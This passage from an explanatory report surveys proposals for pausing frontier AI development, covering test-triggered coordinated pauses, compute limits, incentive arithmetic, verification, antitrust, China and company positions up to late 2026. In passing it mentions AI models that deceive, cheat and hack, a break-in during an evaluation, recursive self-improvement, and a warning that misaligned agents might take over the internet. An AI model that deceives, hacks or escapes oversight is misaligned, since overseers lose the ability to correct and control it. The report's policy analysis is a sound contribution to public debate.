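| Enforcement | What happens to a company that carries on? | It pays a fine or loses its chip licences |
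| Verification | How would anyone know? | Inspectors visit data centres |
| Resumption | When can work restart, and who says so? | The repaired model passes harder tests |

### Coordinated pausing

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause their largest experiments, regardless of what those experiments had shown. In *Coordinated pausing*, published six months later, Alaga and Schuett proposed a pause that would begin only if testing revealed something dangerous.

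Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps. Developers test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers are told, and they do the same. The first developer then isolates the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which they suggest setting higher than the threshold that started the pause.

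They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge:

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or outsiders | Anyone can read the published results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
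| Single auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett rank the voluntary version last because money and prestige may outweigh public pressure, and because developers could design tests that their own models pass. They doubt that companies would sign a binding agreement with one another. They find the single auditor especially promising because every model would face the same tests and the auditor would have enough access to notice some cheating. In 2023 they thought only one organisation could fill that role: ARC Evals, which has since become METR, the group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

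A single auditor's mistake could stop every company, because one failed test triggers an industry-wide pause. If five companies each submitted ten harmless models a year, and the tests wrongly failed 1% of them, the chance of at least one needless pause in a year would be about 39%. Alaga and Schuett want a very high threshold for this reason, but raising the threshold also lets through more models that are dangerous. They don't specify its level or define "similar", the term that determines which other companies have to stop. Rivals would have a strong incentive to argue that their own models were different.

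Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during such an evaluation, so a pause triggered by a failed test would have come too late to prevent it.

### The Compute Pause Button

The September 2025 report *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a different trigger, a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. Its eight authors, one of them from the campaign group PauseAI, argue that tests cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of. The number of calculations is easier to measure and is known before training begins. Regulatory proposals they cite use figures such as 10²⁵ calculations for a training run and 10²⁰ calculations a second for a cluster of chips.

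A cluster at the second limit would reach the first, 10²⁵ calculations, in about 28 hours. A much smaller cluster of about 1,600 chips could reach it in six months if each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages in training. A limit on cluster size therefore can't replace a limit on the total calculations in a training run.

Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the number of calculations needed for the same result fell by two-thirds each year, a run of 10²⁵ calculations two years from now would produce a model that takes 9 × 10²⁵ today. The report proposes that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing. Test results would then help set the limit but would not determine when to pause.

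The report proposes intervening at three points:

- Technical controls would be built into the chips. They include a cap on calculations, chip licences, and fixed groups of chips that cannot join a larger cluster.
- Tracking would follow chips and key manufacturing materials from the factory to the user, with a global registry and identity checks on buyers.
- Regulation would set the rules, including export controls and limits on how many chips manufacturers may produce.

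According to the paper, a pause would need a rule, a means of blocking most violations in advance, and later checks to find the rest. It would fail if any of these were missing. The paper compares this system to taxation, in which legislators define what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors look for anyone who has underpaid.

The report leaves open whether governments are willing to build any of this and whether the technology is ready, but it assumes that danger comes mainly from large training runs. This assumption has weakened because developers now worry about AI systems that speed up AI research, much of which consists of small experiments. A laboratory could run 100 experiments of 10²³ calculations each, using as much computing as one forbidden run, without any single experiment reaching the limit. A pause aimed at automated research would have to cap a laboratory's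 total research computing, which requires much closer inspection of its work.

### Building the brake before deciding to use it

Most of the report's mechanisms come from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction. MIRI wants a halt, but it separates the decision to halt from the preparation for one. Governments would first locate the advanced chips, train inspectors and pass the necessary laws, so that they could stop development quickly if they chose to.

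Preparing first has two advantages. Governments that disagree about the danger can still agree to prepare for it, much as people who expect no fire will pay for a fire brigade. Preparing first also gives governments an earlier start on work that takes a long time. If chips that run only approved work took five years to develop and deploy, the upper end of MIRI's estimate, governments that waited until 2027 to start would not have them until 2032.

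The objection to these preparations is that a worldwide chip registry and a way to switch chips off would give governments new power even if they never ordered a pause, and the first serious scare might tempt them to use it. MIRI's researchers accept that the agreement they want could create openings for authoritarian rule, expose companies' secrets to inspectors, and sacrifice the American lead and useful technology, but they consider racing towards superhuman AI more dangerous. Someone who thinks that danger is remote will find these drawbacks too great, though the registry alone would have far smaller drawbacks than a halt.

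### Why each company would rather continue

Two hypothetical companies, A and B, are considering a six-month pause. The table gives invented figures for each company's gain, in billions of dollars, after subtracting the share of the expected harm it would bear itself.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A continues | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

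If B pauses, A gets 10 by continuing and 6 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and nothing by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing, and the same is true of B. Both therefore continue and get 3 each, although each would get 6 if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the labs in July.

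An agreement changes the result only if cheating costs enough. Let F be the penalty in billions and q the chance of catching a company that continues. If the other company pauses, cheating is worth 10 − qF and pausing is worth 6, so pausing is better when

qF > 4

If qF exceeds 4, pausing is also the better choice when the other company cheats, because continuing is then worth 3 − qF and pausing is worth 0. Pausing is therefore each company's best choice whatever the other does.

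To deter cheating, the penalty has to exceed $8 billion if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and $40 billion if they catch one in ten. The largest fine in Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day, would come to about $3.65 billion over six months, which would be too little here even if inspectors caught every cheat.

Inspectors can also accuse an honest company by mistake. If they do so with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)F > 4. With q at 50% and f at 10%, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion, and an honest company would lose more than $1 billion on average to false accusations. Better evidence is therefore more useful than a bigger fine, because it deters cheating without driving honest companies away from the agreement.

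Faster enforcement helps even more. If inspectors always found and stopped a violation within a month, the cheat would gain about $0.67 billion instead of $4 billion, so a $1 billion fine would deter it. The company that paused would lose about $1 billion instead of $6 billion.

Fast detection might make fines unnecessary. Dividing the figures in the table by six gives monthly gains. If cheating for a month ends the pause for both companies, the cheating company gains $0.67 billion that month and loses $0.5 billion in every later month that the pause would have lasted. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if at least two months of the pause would have remained after that. It still pays in the last month, when there are no later months to lose. If AI systems are improving themselves, a single month's lead might also be worth far more than these figures.

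If two companies pause, a third that never signed the agreement can still overtake them. Anthropic acted on a similar worry in February 2026, when, Dawn reports, it withdrew a safety pledge and said it would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals had nearly caught up. OpenAI slowed down alone in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and a finding that its coming model, Astra, might pose critical cybersecurity risks. That month, Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. A company can evidently pause alone for a few weeks, but a six-month pause would be a much larger sacrifice.

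### Checking that a pause is real

A pause is harder to verify than most arms-control agreements. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that the chips and data have many other uses. The company cites the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles as proof that rivals can inspect each other, but says such arrangements took decades to build.

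A lower limit on the size of training runs would prevent more of the dangerous work but be harder to police. It would take 1,600 chips to complete a run of 10²⁵ calculations in six months. At about a kilowatt for each chip and its cooling, they would draw 1.6 megawatts, which is easy to hide in an industrial building. A run of 10²⁷ calculations in the same time would take 160,000 chips and 160 megawatts. Electricity companies and chip suppliers might notice a project that large, and it might be visible in satellite images.

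Random inspections of known sites would not be enough. If inspectors visited 5% of 1,000 registered data centres each month, they would have about a 26% chance of visiting a particular one within six months. Even if they recognised every violation they saw, the penalty in the two-company example would have to exceed $15 billion. Inspections would also miss any unregistered site.

People who work inside the companies are a better source of information about forbidden training runs. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes that each frontier company give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors in their offices. An evaluator who attends meetings and can see which jobs the chips are running would have a good chance of noticing a forbidden run. Alaga and Schuett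 suggest adding a whistleblower programme. Hiding a large project from its own engineers is difficult, although a government running a secret laboratory could choose its staff more carefully and punish anyone who talked.

### The antitrust obstacle

A pause agreed between competitors would restrict output, and agreements to do that are highly suspect under competition law. Companies that agreed to delay their next models could face government prosecution and customer lawsuits, even if safety was their only motive. Alaga and Schuett say that some scholars think such an agreement might violate American and European law.

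They suggest that each developer could sign separately with an auditor or an industry body instead of with its competitors. This may help less than they hope, because a pause depends on each developer joining on the understanding that the others will too. American courts have found that competitors who joined on that understanding had made an illegal agreement, even though they dealt only through a common partner.

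A government can remove most of the antitrust obstacle by ordering the pause itself, because the companies would then be obeying a law rather than making an agreement among themselves. It could also give them a limited exemption, and Alaga and Schuett say there are precedents for this in other industries. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful coordination is legally challenging and needs government support. Companies can already share safety research and accept outside evaluators with much less legal risk, because neither requires them to agree on when to release a product.

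### Including China

No court could make both the United States and China pay a fine for breaking a pause agreement, so each would have to deter violations by threatening to resume its own AI development. Early detection would therefore be essential, and each government would have a reason to want inspectors in the other's data centres while refusing them in its own.

Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while maintaining its restrictions on advanced chips. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he backs restrictions on chipmaking equipment and measures against copying American models. He takes this position because he thinks a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. To China's government, this combination can look like a request to stay behind. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the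 Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve an American monopoly.

Washington also can't deter China from cheating by threatening to withhold chips that its export controls already block, but it could offer to sell some in return for inspections. That would give China a reason to take part, though if the agreement later collapsed, the United States would have strengthened a rival.

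American officials raised the opposite fear in June, that a slowdown would give China an advantage. Washinmura's *Anthropic Calls for Global Pause on Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) reports that President Trump nevertheless said he had discussed cooperation on AI safety with China. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. If either government suspects that the other has lost control of an AI system, it needs a way to ask, though a hotline cannot verify a pause.

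### What the companies have asked for

In its June paper, Anthropic asked for an option to pause, not an immediate halt. Its stated concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. It thought a company could pause alone immediately but would accomplish much less, because another company would take the lead. Quartz (2026) reported that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the paper, told CNN the industry had a gas pedal and no brake. Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but the paper leaves all three open.

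OpenAI had published its own position a day earlier. It said that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. The two companies disagreed less than this suggests, since OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Anthropic started with what the laboratories could arrange and OpenAI with who had the right to decide, and a pause requires answers to both questions.

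On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Like MIRI, the signatories want the means to slow down before anyone decides to do so. They do not join MIRI in calling for a halt, and that presumably made it easier for OpenAI to endorse the statement as a company.

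Amodei went further in September and said that the industry must slow down now. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

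1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of its rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. That would not address the danger that worries Amodei most, because AI systems can speed up AI research inside the laboratory without being released.

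By pacing, Amodei means allowing more time for safety work and outside checks while training continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". That is hard to reconcile with his company's statement in a June paper that a temporary pause would be a good option to have. The new essay outlines a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A speed limit would need most of the same mechanisms as a pause, because someone would have to measure the speed and stop any company that exceeded the limit.

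### The opposition

Many critics suspect a commercial motive. Fortune (2026) and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) both pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares just before its June paper appeared. A pause could help whichever company was ahead when it began. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and grants that the concern may be genuine, but he notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. These objections are a good reason to give the decision to someone else, but a weaker reason to reject a pause, which would also cost Anthropic sales just when it wanted to impress investors.

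David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the June order against Anthropic, attacked the company's pause proposal on X, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause*. In October 2025, he had accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that would favour it. Washinmura reports that White House officials also saw the June proposal as a way to exaggerate risks and slow competitors.

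Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes the premise that AI is too dangerous for open competition. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said about AI, and that the way to develop it safely was in the open. Outside scrutiny does find faults that a company misses, but finding a fault doesn't settle what to do when no one knows how to fix it. Huang also has a commercial interest, because a long pause in training would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips.

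The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that people called for a pause in 2023 and no catastrophe followed. That record should lower confidence in anyone who predicted disaster within three years, but it is weaker evidence about systems far more capable than those of 2023. The project also published its criticism in June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

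Trump's opposition matters most, because the second and third of Amodei's steps need the US government. Alberto reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

### What has been agreed and built

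On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which was represented by Huang. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a board committee responsible for the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor or standard set of tests, so it falls short of Alaga and Schuett's single-auditor version even leaving aside the question of pausing.

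Measured against the six parts of a pause, the position in early December 2026 is this:

| Part | Agreed or in use | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None | Failed tests, a computing limit, or a speed limit on self-improvement |
| Decision-maker | None | A shared auditor, governments or an international body |
| Scope | None | Training and use, total computing, or public release only |
| Enforcement | None | Fines, contractual penalties or chip licences |
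| Verification | Evaluators at work inside Anthropic and promised at OpenAI; outside auditors promised under the accord | Chip registry and international inspections |
| Resumption | None | A safety threshold stricter than the trigger |

The evaluators are the most useful part of a pause mechanism so far because they could confirm that a company had stopped. They have nothing to confirm yet because no company has agreed to stop when another does.

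British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he wanted the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to sign an international agreement on AI called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve the public. The government's AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

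The first principle implies some kind of stop mechanism, and the third could support the inspections that a pause requires. But the published outline contains no commitment to pause, no trigger and no penalty. The United States would also have to sign under a president who has dismissed international guardrails. International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that leaders are due to consider the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is right, the summit will come at least two months too late. Burnham has said that the world cannot wait for it.
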